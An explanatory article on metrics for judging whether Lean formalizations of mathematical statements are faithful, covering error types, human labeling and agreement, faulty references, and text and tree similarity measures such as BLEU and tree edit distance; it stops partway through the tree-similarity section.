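# Metrics for judging whether an autoformalized statement is correct

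## What has to be measured

Statement autoformalization is the automatic translation of a mathematical statement, without its proof, from natural language into a formal language in which a program called a proof assistant can check proofs. Writing mathematics for a proof assistant by hand is slow. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formalization of the Four Color Theorem took nearly five years and that of Kepler's conjecture more than a decade. Language models now translate more statements than anyone can read, so researchers rely on metrics to judge which translations are correct.

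### A statement in Lean

Most of this research uses Lean, a proof assistant with its own programming language, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Mathlib contains definitions of concepts such as group, prime number and continuous function, and theorems about them. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) parsed Mathlib and counted 243,797 formal objects, including 139,933 theorems.

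Take a fact from a first course in algebra: a finite group of even order contains an element a ≠ 1 with a = a⁻¹. (A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1 and an inverse a⁻¹ for each a; its order is the number of its elements.) The proof is short. Pair each element with its inverse. The elements without a partner are those equal to their own inverse, and in a group of even order there must be an even number of them. Since 1 is one, there is at least one more. In Lean the statement looks like this:

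```lean
theorem even_order {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (h : Even (Fintype.card G)) :
    ∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹ := by sorry
```

The first line introduces G as a finite group. The second adds the hypothesis `h` that G has an even number of elements. The conclusion follows the colon, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof.

Lean checks a statement separately from its proof. It first type-checks the statement (researchers also say that the statement "compiles"), which means checking that every name refers to something that exists and every function receives arguments of the right kind. For example, `Even G` fails if `G` is a group, because the order of a group is a number and can be even, but the group itself can't. Type-checking establishes only that a statement is well formed, so `2 + 2 = 5` passes. If someone then supplies a proof, Lean's kernel checks that it proves exactly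 the statement as written.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The mildest is a double check mark in the editor. The next checks list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes any `sorry` in an earlier lemma, and replay the stored proofs through the kernel. If the proof's author may be cheating, a tool called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy. All of these checks presuppose that the formal statement matches its intended meaning, and even comparator relies on someone having written the trusted copy correctly.

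### One source, three candidates

A *candidate* is a system's formal statement that has not yet been judged. A *reference statement* is a formal version of the same source, normally written or checked by a person. The Lean code above is the reference for the three candidates below, where `card G` is short for `Fintype.card G`.

| | Hypothesis | Conclusion | Compiles | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
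| Reference | `Even (card G)` | `∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹` | yes | yes |
| Candidate 1 | `card G % 2 = 0` | `∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹` | yes | yes |
| Candidate 2 | `Even (card G)` | `∃ a : G, a = a⁻¹` | yes | no |
| Candidate 3 | `Group.HasEvenOrder G` | `∃ a : G, a ≠ 1 ∧ a = a⁻¹` | no | no |

Candidate 1 comes from Liu and colleagues, who use it to illustrate their metric. The other two are invented. The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division, so Candidate 1 expresses evenness differently from the reference but makes the same claim.

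Candidate 2 omits the condition a ≠ 1. Since 1 = 1⁻¹ in every group, a = 1 always works, whether or not the group has even order. A prover can prove this in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof, but it doesn't establish the original theorem about groups of even order.

Candidate 3 uses a definition that Mathlib does not contain, so Lean stops with an error. A reader can guess what the name should mean, and the statement would be correct if a suitable definition were added. But in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers had to count every output that failed to compile as unfaithful, however close to correct it looked.

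People who build formal libraries, train provers on translated problems, or use formal checks on a language model's answers face the same problem as the mathematician. So do engineers who want a proof that software or an AI system meets a specification first written in words.

### What faithfulness means

A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses the same mathematical claim as the source statement. A source statement can have many faithful formalizations. The grading instructions in *FormalRx* (2026) allow different variable names, reordered expressions, and logically equivalent forms such as ¬(a ∧ b) and ¬a ∨ ¬b. Competent mathematicians can also choose different library definitions, such as Mathlib's `Set` or its type of finite sets, `Finset`.

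Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, build this variety into a formal definition. For a source statement N they posit a probability distribution D over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. A candidate F is then ε-faithful if

Pr [ T ⊢ F ↔ I ] ≥ 1 − ε, with I drawn at random from D.

Here T is the background theory (Lean with Mathlib), and T ⊢ F ↔ I means that T proves F and I equivalent. The definition has the merit of not requiring a single correct answer, but provable equivalence is too weak a condition. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two theorems of T are provably equivalent, because T proves each of them. Candidate 2 is a theorem, and so is every correct version of the group statement, so the definition, read literally, makes Candidate 2 perfectly faithful, with ε = 0. Making "the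 same claim" is therefore a stricter condition than logical equivalence, and harder to define.

### How a translation misses its source

A translator can drop a hypothesis. One textbook statement in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is that a matrix group, a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Their translation agent included both closure conditions but not the requirement that the matrices be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set {0} satisfies all the hypotheses without containing the identity, and the Lean statement is false. Dropping a hypothesis usually makes a statement stronger, although *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists missing hypotheses among the errors that make a statement weaker and easier to prove. One example in its own taxonomy is a Lean statement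 that omits finite-dimensionality, without which the theorem does not hold.

Formalization can also change a variable's domain, and the change is often hard to see because some familiar symbols have unfamiliar meanings in Lean. The grading prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several: the natural numbers include 0, subtraction on them stops at 0, division on whole numbers rounds down, and division by 0 gives 0. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true for all integers, but for natural numbers it fails at a = 2, b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and the left side equals 3.

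Candidate 2 shows a weakened conclusion. Adding a single character can strengthen one. With `∃!` ("there is exactly one") in place of `∃`, the group statement becomes false, because there is a group of order four in which three elements other than 1 are their own inverses. The two errors can also occur together. In another item from Zhang and colleagues, the source asserts that an analytic function g on a domain in the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and g takes every loop in the domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent's version of the loop condition requires only that *some* shrinkable loop exist at the relevant point, which is always true because the constant loop qualifies. Weakening this condition makes the whole statement too strong, since it now implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. The function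 g(z) = z on the plane without the origin is a counterexample.

A formal statement can also include hypotheses that the original lacks. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) describes a library in which twenty entries are labeled as narrower than the textbook claim. In eleven of these, the theorem assumes a structure that already contains the textbook conclusion, and the proof only extracts it. In the extreme case, the hypotheses contradict one another, so no object satisfies them and the statement is *vacuously* true whatever its conclusion. A change of domain alone can cause this. For example, if "let x be a negative integer" is translated with x as a natural number and x < 0, no such x exists.

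These categories overlap, and they leave out some errors, such as swapping two quantifiers. The statement "every a has some b with ab = 1" is true in any group, but "some b has ab = 1 for every a" is false in every group with more than one element. Mohammad and Sheikh use four classes, including quantifier and hypothesis errors, and report that these covered 94% of the human-labelled errors in a pilot sample of 400 outputs.

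Some errors are easier to notice than others. Attempts to prove a false statement fail, which gives someone a reason to recheck it. A trivial or vacuous statement is easy to prove, so it enters a benchmark or training set as a success.

### Scoring a metric

A metric can accept an unfaithful candidate or reject a faithful one. Li and colleagues explain that when the metric serves as the reward in training, accepting unfaithful statements teaches the system to write them, while rejecting valid rewordings hinders its learning. Researchers therefore measure the two mistakes separately, against labels from human experts. Suppose experts have labelled 100 candidates, and a metric then judges the same 100.

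| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Metric rejects | 13 | 57 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are faithful, here 27/30 = 90%. *Recall* is the share of faithful candidates that the metric accepts, 27/40 = 67.5%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, (27 + 57)/100 = 84%.

A metric's accuracy depends heavily on the share of candidates that are correct. Liu and colleagues tested metrics on 200 pairs of formal statements, of which experts judged 35% equivalent. A test for identical text, ignoring spaces, accepted no pairs, so its recall was 0% and its precision was undefined. Its accuracy was still 65%, because it rejected the 65% of pairs that were not equivalent.

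*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). In the table, p is 0.84. The metric accepts 30% of the candidates and the experts 40%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the candidates and both would reject 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. That makes c = 0.54 and kappa 0.30/0.46, or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance; the identical-text test scores 0. Kappa can also be used to compare human raters. On 47 translations about which two reviewers agreed, Zhang and colleagues found that a third matched them 76.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18. An automatic judge had already rejected all 47 and most of them were bad, and raters who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance.

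Small samples also make precision estimates uncertain. In one audit by the same researchers, the human majority confirmed 44 of 46 accepted translations, a precision of 95.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.5% to 98.8%.

### Right about statements, right about systems

Someone filtering training data needs correct verdicts on individual statements. Someone comparing two translation systems needs only the right order, and a metric with many individual errors can provide it. Zhang and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let the metric wrongly reject a fraction f of faithful candidates and wrongly accept a fraction m of unfaithful ones. A system whose compiling outputs are faithful at rate s then has an accepted share of

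m + (1 − f − m)s.

As long as f + m is below 1, the score grows with s. With f = m = 10%, a system that is 70% faithful scores 66% and one that is 99% faithful scores 89.2%. Both scores are too low, but they rank the systems correctly. Individual rejections are less reliable for the stronger system. Only 8% of them are real errors, compared with 79% for the weaker system, so a person who discarded every translation the metric rejected from the stronger system would mostly be throwing away good ones.

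The ranking is reliable only if f and m are the same for both systems, and they may not be. Suppose one system is 80% faithful but tends to produce unusual encodings, so the metric wrongly rejects a quarter of its faithful statements. A second system is 70% faithful and writes conventional Lean, so the metric wrongly rejects only 5% of its faithful statements. If m is 10% for both, the more faithful system scores 62% and the less faithful one 69.5%. This is a practical risk, because a review in the same work of the language model GPT-5.2 as a judge found that it rejected equivalent but non-standard encodings.

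### With and without a reference

A *reference-based* metric compares the candidate with a reference statement, for example by measuring textual or structural similarity or by trying to prove the two equivalent. *Reference-free* metrics, which use no reference statement, include compile rates, certain formal checks, back-translation into natural language and trained alignment scores. Language models that grade translations can be of either kind. *FormalRx* gives its grader a corrected formal statement for comparison, while Zhang and colleagues give their judges only the source and the Lean code.

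*ProofBridge* (2025) argues for using a reference because nobody knows how to measure directly whether a Lean theorem matches an English one, whereas Lean itself can check whether two Lean theorems are logically equivalent. This requires a reference that exists and is correct. Liu and colleagues call their metric unsuitable for benchmarks with poor references or none. A candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference passes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about their metric, and a correct candidate can fail against a faulty reference. Often there is no reference. For example, the 227 statements that Zhang and colleagues took from four open textbooks had no Lean version.

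Reference-free metrics can cover such material, but all except the compile rate, which ignores the source, must relate the natural-language source to the Lean statement. Li and colleagues object that when a learned judge does this, its verdict comes with no proof that anyone can check.

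## Human judgment as the standard

Researchers test a metric against the verdicts of people who have read the source statement and the Lean code and decided whether the two mean the same thing. These reviewers have to know the mathematics well enough to notice a missing hypothesis, and Mathlib well enough to notice when it defines a familiar symbol in an unusual way. Three reviewers working for Zhang and colleagues gave the matrix-group translation scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, although it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of every non-invertible matrix as 0.

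### How reviewers produce a label

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) introduced the largest set of labels, ProofNetVerif, in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*. They ran several language models on ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises with reference statements, and judged every translation by hand twice to catch their own mistakes. Each of ProofNetVerif's 3,752 rows contains a source statement, a reference, a candidate, and a yes or no label for whether the candidate is faithful to the source. The label is yes for 1,142 rows (30%). The candidates come from 2023 and 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, and newer systems may make a different mix of mistakes.

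In *ASSESS*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the EPLA dataset from ProofNet and miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level competition problems. Four models translated the problems, the researchers discarded translations that did not compile, and seven people with a mathematical background labeled the rest and cross-checked the labels. EPLA has 1,247 pairs of a candidate and a reference, 831 from miniF2F and 416 from ProofNet. Each pair has three yes-or-no labels, which cover whether the two statements are equivalent, whether they have similar structure as written, and whether they have similar structure after rewriting that preserves their meaning. The structural labels were added because a translation with one small, fixable mistake is more useful than a hopeless one, and an equivalence label alone does not distinguish them.

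EPLA labels compare two Lean statements, whereas ProofNetVerif labels compare a Lean statement with an English one. The 200 pairs on which Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested their equivalence metric, BEq, also consist of two formal statements. A label that compares a candidate with a formal reference shows whether the candidate is faithful to the English only if the reference is faithful too.

Zhang and colleagues had reviewers score each translation from 0 to 10 on a written scale. A 7 or 8 means that the Lean mostly matches but is noticeably too strong or too weak, a 9 allows a tiny mismatch, and a 10 is a full match. Translations that score at least 9 count as faithful. One expert scored 72 translations that a language model had accepted. Three blinded reviewers then scored all 67 compiling translations that had failed the work's automatic criterion, which requires two language models to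 each give at least 9. The same three reviewers scored 59 translations that another system, Harmonic's Aristotle, had produced from randomly chosen statements. In these last two batches, the majority verdict determined the label.

A cut-off at 9 gives a score of 8 the same label as a 0. Two translations each got an 8 from two of the three reviewers, and both count as unfaithful even though those reviewers thought them mostly right.

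The four reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science. Two of the three who formed the majority also co-wrote the paper, and both reported using language models a little (2 on a ten-point scale). Even this slight reliance is somewhat awkward, because the labels are then used to test language models.

In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts independently relabel 200 pairs from their own data pipeline, including both pairs it had accepted and pairs it had rejected. The rejected pairs were needed to measure how often a judge rejects good translations.

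| Labels | Size | Candidate compared with | Form of the label | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNetVerif | 3,752 | source | yes or no | every candidate judged twice |
| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | 200 | reference | yes or no | expert labelers |
| EPLA | 1,247 | reference | three yes-or-no labels | seven experts, cross-checking |
| Zhang and colleagues | 67 and 59 | source | 0 to 10, cut at 9 | majority of three blinded reviewers |
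| Pu and colleagues | 200 | source | yes or no | independent relabeling |

None of these safeguards catches every error. Having a reviewer judge each candidate twice catches slips of attention, but a reviewer who doesn't know that Mathlib assigns an inverse even to singular matrices will miss the problem both times. If reviewers instead discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus, someone who knows the convention can tell the others. However, the group may also follow its most confident member, and the final label doesn't record the dispute. Independent votes do record it, so researchers can measure disagreement, but two reviewers who miss a problem will outvote the one who notices it.

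### How far reviewers agree

Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of the random sample of Aristotle's translations. Zhang and colleagues also examined 69 translations that compiled but that the language model GPT-5.2 had rejected, 64 from their own agent and 5 from Aristotle. Pairs agreed on 69.6% to 74.6% of these, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.27.

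The gap between the two figures comes from how often each reviewer rejects a translation. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, Reviewer 3 accepted 18, or 27%. Reviewer 4 scored 62 of them and accepted 8, or 13%. At these rates, independent verdicts would agree 67% of the time. The highest agreement between any pair on the 69 translations was 74.6%, which at these rates is 7.5 points above chance out of a possible 33, a kappa of about 0.23. Because Reviewer 3 accepts translations at about twice Reviewer 4's rate, the two must disagree on at least 14%, which caps their kappa at about 0.57.

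Lopsided verdicts are only part of the explanation, though. On the random sample, the same two reviewers accepted 86% and 82%, and chance agreement was even higher, at 73%. Yet kappa, calculated from the published counts, is roughly 0.4 for the pair that agreed least and 0.67 for the pair that agreed most. So reviewers do agree less about the rejected translations. An automatic judge had already removed most of the clearly good translations, and a larger share of the rest was debatable. Some of the agreement on the random sample also comes from a rule that translations that do not compile count as unfaithful, which applied to six of the 59. One reviewer still gave a 10 to a non-compiling translation about the fundamental group of a product space, while the other two followed the instructions and gave it 0.

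Given the counts, only Reviewers 3 and 4, the two authors, can have agreed on 91.1% of the sample. Their agreement may simply reflect a shared understanding of the scale. Of the three reviewers, Reviewer 2, who is not an author, accepted the most translations in the rejected batch but the smallest share in the random sample. Reviewer 2 was therefore not consistently strict or lenient, and no change to the cut-off would make the three agree.

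Evaluators also disagree when they rank translations instead of accepting or rejecting them. In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had two evaluators rank three formalizations of each of 100 statements: the benchmark's own, one by GPT-4.1 and one by a much smaller model. Ties were allowed, so 13 rankings were possible. The evaluators chose the same ranking for 38% of the miniF2F statements and 22% of the ProofNet statements, which involve more advanced mathematics. When formalizations were compared two at a time, the evaluators agreed in 70.0% of cases for miniF2F and 68.7% for ProofNet.

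### A property that comes with the type

Some disputes would survive any amount of care. One exercise in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues asks the reader to show that the map φ from a group G to the product G × H, given by φ(x) = (x, 1), is an injective homomorphism. *Injective* means that different elements go to different places, and *homomorphism* means that φ(xy) = φ(x)φ(y). Aristotle translated the exercise like this:

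```lean
theorem inl_injective (G H : Type*) [Group G] [Group H] :
    Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H) := by sorry
```

`MonoidHom.inl G H` is Mathlib's name for exactly this map. It is a *bundled* homomorphism, which means that the object consists of a function together with proofs that the function respects multiplication and the identity. Its type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism, and the theorem adds that it is injective. A translator could also have spelled out both halves:

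```lean
theorem inl_both (G H : Type*) [Group G] [Group H]
    (φ : G → G × H) (hφ : ∀ x, φ x = (x, 1)) :
    Function.Injective φ ∧ ∀ x y, φ (x * y) = φ x * φ y := by sorry
```

The three reviewers gave the short version 7, 10 and 6, so by majority it counts as unfaithful. The case for accepting it is that a type is part of a statement. A reader who knows Mathlib can tell from the line that the map is an injective homomorphism, and a Mathlib author would probably write it that way. The case against is that the exercise requires two proofs and the Lean theorem only one. The homomorphism property isn't part of the theorem's conclusion, because someone already proved it when the map was added to Mathlib.

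Both sides understand the Lean code correctly. They disagree about whether "the same claim" refers to what a statement asserts or to what remains to be proved, and the answer plausibly depends on how the statement will be used. The short version is fine for a library, but it leaves out half of the exercise if the goal is to train a prover. Zhang and colleagues kept the majority label and reported that, under the alternative label, their automatic criterion would agree with the humans on 55 of the 59 cases instead of 54.

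### Sources that are false or unclear

In the same benchmark, the researchers flag 18 of the 227 source statements as defective. Nine are false as printed in the textbook. Seven lost information when they were extracted from it, such as a statement that refers to an interval I "as above" without the earlier text that describes it. The other two use "matrix group" without defining it, and the term could mean any subgroup of the invertible matrices or only a closed one.

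One of the false statements is that if X is a Hausdorff space (any two distinct points have neighborhoods that do not overlap) and two continuous maps from X to Y agree on a dense subset of X, then they are equal. Y has to be Hausdorff, not X. If a translator copies the mistake, the Lean statement is faithful but false. Correcting it gives a true theorem that the source does not state. Only the copy meets the definition of faithfulness, but many people who wanted the theorem would prefer the corrected version.

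For three of the false statements, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing hypotheses, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated them as written. Zhang and colleagues count neither choice as a translation error. This policy is sensible for counting a system's mistakes, but it does not provide a yes-or-no label for a metric to reproduce.

As translators improve, they make fewer errors of their own, so defective textbook statements account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The 18 defective statements make up 8% of the benchmark. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, they account for 9 of the 64 rejected translations by the researchers' own agent (14%), 9 of 29 by Claude Opus 5.5 (31%), and 10 of 25 by GPT-6 Astra (40%).

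Researchers can also remove unclear statements beforehand. Pu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, giving each translation a reward of 1 or 0. They dropped statements whose wording allows several reasonable formalizations from the training data, because the reward would have no definite right value. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the data less like the textbooks and papers that people want to formalize, where ambiguous wording is common.

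### Errors in reference statements

People also write the reference statements, and they can make mistakes. Poiroux and colleagues examined two published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, whose references had originally been written for Lean 3, and found formalization mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 31.8%. In each of three rounds, they read every statement, checked whether an automatic prover's proofs exploited a flaw, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. The corrected version, ProofNet#, changes only the references, so earlier results from reference-free metrics remain valid, but reference-based scores have to be recomputed.

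Zhang, Valentino and colleagues give examples of such mistakes in references that people had supposedly validated. In a ProofNet exercise, A is a nonempty set of real numbers that is bounded below, −A is the set of their negatives, and the goal is to prove that inf A = −sup(−A). The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound, and the supremum, sup, is the least upper bound. The reference omits the minus sign in front of sup, so for A = {1} it becomes 1 = −1. A miniF2F problem asks for a proof that the minimum of an expression is 12, but the reference, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, states only that the expression is never below 12. It omits that some value of x reaches 12, so it would still be true with 11 in place of 12.

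Suppose a system translates the exercise about infima correctly. A metric based on text similarity will give this candidate a high score, since it differs from the reference by only one minus sign, but a candidate that repeats the reference's mistake will score higher. A metric based on proving the two statements equivalent will reject the correct candidate and accept the faulty one. A better prover would not help, because the correct candidate is true and the reference is false, and no correct proof leads from a true statement to a false one. A language model that grades with the reference in view, or a person who labels pairs of formal statements, may notice the mistake, but will reach the same wrong verdict if they only compare the two statements.

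A reference that is too weak causes a different kind of error. The correct version of the minimum problem implies the reference, but proving the correct version from the reference requires finding a value of x at which the expression equals 12. A prover with tight limits may well not find one, in which case the faithful candidate fails and one that claims only the lower bound passes.

These errors can distort a system's overall score. If each of the 118 faulty references causes a metric to reject the faithful translation, a system that translates all 371 exercises perfectly scores 68.2%. A system that was trained on the benchmark and reproduces its mistakes can score higher. The errors can also affect EPLA's labels. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took EPLA's ProofNet references from a version published by the AI company DeepSeek, and one of the two versions that Poiroux and colleagues found faulty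 was also DeepSeek's. Unless someone corrected DeepSeek's version in between, some of the labels on EPLA's 416 ProofNet pairs probably record agreement with a wrong reference.

### Labels as evidence

A human label, then, is a measurement with an error of its own, and this limits what a test against labels can detect. Suppose a fraction e of the labels is wrong, independently of the metric's own mistakes. A metric with true accuracy a then appears to have accuracy

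a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the human labels are wrong (e = 5%), a perfect metric scores 95%, one that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The metrics stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores are a tenth smaller than the gaps between their true accuracies. A metric that scores 95% on such labels may already be perfect, and further gains could mean that it is reproducing the reviewers' recurring mistakes.

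The assumption that human judges and the metric make independent errors is often wrong. People and a language model can overlook the same convention and accept the same bad translation, which makes the metric look better than it is. Lean checks later showed that the human majority vote in Zhang and colleagues' study had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, and both language-model judges had also accepted one of the three.

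Adding reviewers helps most when their errors are independent. If each of three reviewers independently errs on 15% of cases, the majority errs on 3(0.15)²(0.85) + (0.15)³, or about 6%. Errors from inattention are roughly independent. The calculation doesn't apply when two of the three reviewers don't know a Mathlib convention, or in a case like the bundled homomorphism, where a fourth reviewer would only add a vote for one side.

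Such disputes need a written rule, fixed before scoring starts. The rule should settle whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated, whether a translator may repair a false source, and whether a statement that fails only in a degenerate case, such as an empty space, is acceptable. For unfamiliar definitions, reviewers can look up the Mathlib code and test the suspicious case, such as the inverse of a singular matrix, instead of trusting the name. Each statement should also be checked to make sure it is paired with its own Lean code. Zhang and colleagues had to exclude three items because the expert saw code that belonged to a different statement.

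Publishing each reviewer's scores, and not only the final label, lets readers see how much a result depends on the voting rule. For example, the automatic criterion's precision on the random sample is 95.7% when a majority vote decides whether a translation is correct. All three reviewers scored 44 of the 46 translations that the criterion accepted, and they unanimously accepted 32 of those 44, so the precision under a unanimity rule is 72.7%.

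## Similarity of text and of expression trees

The simplest way to compare a candidate with a reference statement is to look at how the two are written. Metrics that do this range from checking whether the texts are identical to counting the edits needed to turn one expression into the other.

### Exact match

*Exact match* accepts a candidate if it is the same string as the reference, ignoring spaces. Because a theorem's name doesn't affect its meaning, researchers usually give both statements the same name before comparing them. A candidate that passes has the same meaning as the reference, but few equivalent candidates pass. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran the test on EPLA, it accepted 54 of the 614 equivalent candidates from miniF2F and 9 of the 244 from ProofNet.

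Exact match made more sense in the first neural experiments. In *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) trained translation networks on about a million pairs of a LaTeX sentence and a statement in Mizar, an older formal language. A program had generated the LaTeX from the Mizar, so each sentence had one original to recover. The best network reproduced 65.73% of 105,247 test statements exactly. However, more than half of the test sentences also occurred in the training data, and a network that matched 57.7% of the whole test set matched only 37.6% of the sentences absent from the training data. The researchers also read the mismatches and found that many were correct translations.

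### BLEU

BLEU gives partial credit. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for machine translation, on the idea that a good translation shares many short word sequences with a human one. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, where a token is a word or symbol. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU uses the precision

pₙ = (n-grams of the candidate that match the reference) / (all n-grams of the candidate).

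The matches are *clipped*, which means that an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate made up entirely of colons would have a perfect p₁. The score combines the four precisions in a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

BP is the *brevity penalty*, which lowers the scores of candidates shorter than their references. Without it, a candidate with only a few safe tokens could get high precisions. For a candidate of length c and a reference of length r, BP is exp(1 − r/c) if c < r and 1 otherwise.

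The group statement from the first section serves as a test. The calculation below splits the text at spaces, names every theorem `thm` and omits `:= by sorry`, which leaves 26 tokens in the reference. Brackets stay attached to their neighbors, so `(Fintype.card` and `Fintype.card` are different tokens. Candidate 1 writes evenness as `Fintype.card G % 2 = 0`, and Candidate 2 omits `a ≠ 1`.

| | Tokens | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
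|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (faithful) | 29 | 23/29 | 21/28 | 19/27 | 17/26 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Candidate 2 (unfaithful) | 22 | 22/22 | 21/21 | 19/20 | 17/19 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Candidate 2, the unfaithful one, scores higher. Six tokens of Candidate 1 are unmatched: `Fintype.card`, `G`, `%`, `2`, `0)` and the second `=`, which clipping excludes because the reference has only one. Candidate 2 copies the reference but skips four tokens, so all its tokens match, as do all its n-grams except three that span the gap. The brevity penalty lowers its score by 17%, which still leaves it above Candidate 1. If brackets and commas are separate tokens, the scores rise to 0.81 for Candidate 1 and 0.86 for Candidate 2.

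### From machine translation to ProofNet

Researchers adopted BLEU for autoformalization along with the methods of machine translation. Wang and colleagues used a standard translation system and reported both BLEU and exact matches. BLEU did not always rise with exact matches. When they added one kind of attention mechanism, which weights the words of the source, exact matches rose from 38.1% to 42.0% while BLEU fell from 41.1 to 40.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

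Yuhuai Wu and colleagues used BLEU to compare large language models in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), testing them on 240 algebra and number theory problems from miniF2F with human references in Isabelle. Scores for Google's PaLM models rose steadily as their size increased from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI's Codex scored higher still. The researchers also read Codex's translations of 150 competition problems and found 38 correct, or 25.3%, according to the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025). Codex often failed, for example, to connect the phrase "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's operators for a maximum. BLEU ranked the models plausibly but did not show that Codex, the best of them, mistranslated about three-quarters of the competition problems.

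In *ProofNet*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared BLEU with human verdicts. They split the text at spaces, as above, and used smoothing, which prevents a single zero count from making the whole score zero. With a fixed prompt, Codex translated 13.4% of the exercises correctly and had a BLEU of 25.1. They then tried *prompt retrieval*, which finds the four Mathlib statements most similar to Codex's first attempt and puts them in the prompt for a second attempt. Accuracy rose to 16.1%, but BLEU fell to 14.8.

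The gain in accuracy is at most ten statements, so it is weak evidence that retrieval helps. But a metric that drops by ten points while accuracy holds steady or improves is a poor guide to accuracy, as the researchers concluded. They did not test why it dropped, but style is one plausible reason. Mathlib's theorems are more abstract and general than ProofNet's exercises, so a model that imitates them will share fewer phrases with ProofNet's references.

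A given BLEU score also does not correspond to any particular accuracy. When Codex translated Lean into English, its BLEU score was only 13.2, yet the human judge accepted 62.3% of its translations. The researchers suggest that the score was low because English offers more ways than Lean to write the same thing. On the 200 expert-labeled pairs of Liu, Zheng and colleagues, BLEU with the best possible cut-off was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 65% for rejecting every pair.

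### ChrF, RUBY and CodeBERTScore

Other text metrics are designed to be less sensitive to exact tokens. Zhang, Quan and Freitas (2024) used three of them in *Consistent Autoformalization for Constructing Mathematical Libraries*, alongside a version of BLEU that compares sequences of at most two tokens.

*ChrF* combines the precision and recall of matches between short sequences of characters, so it rates `(Fintype.card` and `Fintype.card` as nearly the same. *RUBY* comes from research on translating code between programming languages. It compares dependency graphs if both texts have them, syntax trees if not, and token sequences if neither is available. *CodeBERTScore* uses a language model trained on code to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each token with the most similar token of the other text and combines the similarities.

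The test material was 274 items from a library for Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. The scores are hard to interpret on their own. The small model Mistral, given no examples, wrote nothing that passed Isabelle's syntax check, but its average CodeBERTScore was 51 out of 100, while its BLEU was 0.3. In another setting, deleting explanations and unrequested proofs from Mistral's output raised RUBY from 29.0 to 44.8 but CodeBERTScore only from 76.4 to 76.9.

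Zhang, Quan and Freitas found that every pair of metrics correlated above 0.6 in all their settings. RUBY had the highest correlations, above 0.85, and they recommend it as a first metric. They had no human labels because they considered expert review too expensive and too subjective. Metrics that measure overlap with the same reference tend to correlate even if the overlap is unrelated to meaning, so these correlations are not evidence against the objection in ProofNet.

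### Operator trees

A line of Lean has a structure that its text shows only indirectly. An *operator tree* makes the structure explicit: each operator is a node, and its arguments are the branches below it. The tree needs no parentheses, because the nesting already determines what belongs together. In simplified form, and without the declaration of G as a finite group, the reference for the group statement has this tree:

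```
→
├─ Even
│  └─ card
│     └─ G
└─ ∃
   ├─ a
   ├─ G
   └─ ∧
      ├─ ≠
      │  ├─ a
      │  └─ 1
      └─ =
         ├─ a
         └─ ⁻¹
            └─ a
```

The *tree edit distance* (TED) between two trees is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. An edit deletes a node (its children move up to its parent), inserts a node, or changes a node's label. To compare trees of different sizes, researchers divide by the number of nodes in the larger one:

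similarity = 1 − distance / max(|T₁|, |T₂|).

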